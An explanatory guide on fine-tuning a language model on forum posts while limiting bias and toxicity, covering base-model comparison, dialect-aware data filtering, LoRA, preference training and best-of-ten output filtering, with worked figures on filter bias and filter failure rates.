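Someone with only a forum dataset and a computer can change the pretraining only by choosing a different model, so they should begin by comparing several downloadable ones. They should give each model the same prompts before training it on the forum posts. Some prompts should concern groups that the forum rarely mentions, and others should use personal names or put the same request in two dialects. Editing a model's word embeddings is a poor substitute for choosing a different model, since it did little to reduce bias in classifiers.

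The next step is to clean the posts. The BabyLM results suggest deleting abusive posts instead of having another model rewrite them. The developer should read a sample of the posts the classifier flags, especially those in dialect. Suppose 10% of a forum's harmless posts are in African American English, and a filter wrongly removes 30% of these but only 5% of the others. The dialect's share of the remaining harmless posts falls to 7.6%, so the model trains on data that underrepresents the members who write that way. The developer also shouldn't delete every post about a minority, because the model would then rely on what it learned in pretraining.

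A cautious way to train is to use LoRA, make few passes over the posts, and add a few dozen carefully written answers on sensitive subjects. LoRA keeps the original weights available for comparison. The developer should train at least two copies with different random seeds and give each the prompts from the first step. The developer can also penalise toxic tokens, but this requires more computing and a set of toxic examples.

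If the forum model is still too hostile, an instruction in the prompt is the easiest correction to try, but it is unreliable. In Li and colleagues' clean model, it lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 32.1 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 31.0. Preference training should come next. The developer can collect pairs of good and bad replies from the forum model and use that same model as the reference, so that the penalty for moving away from it helps preserve the forum's style. Editing individual weights is better suited to a few specific failures that remain.

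An output filter can be added last because it doesn't change the model. One version generates ten replies and posts the one a classifier rates least toxic. If each reply independently has a probability p of being toxic, and the classifier makes no mistakes, all ten are toxic with probability p¹⁰. This is negligible when p is 2% but about 35% when p is 90%, so the filter works worst on the most hostile threads, where toxic replies are most likely. The filter also has the classifier's biases. After each correction, the developer should repeat the dialect prompts and read the replies, because a lower toxicity score may only mean that the model now changes the subject when certain members write to it.
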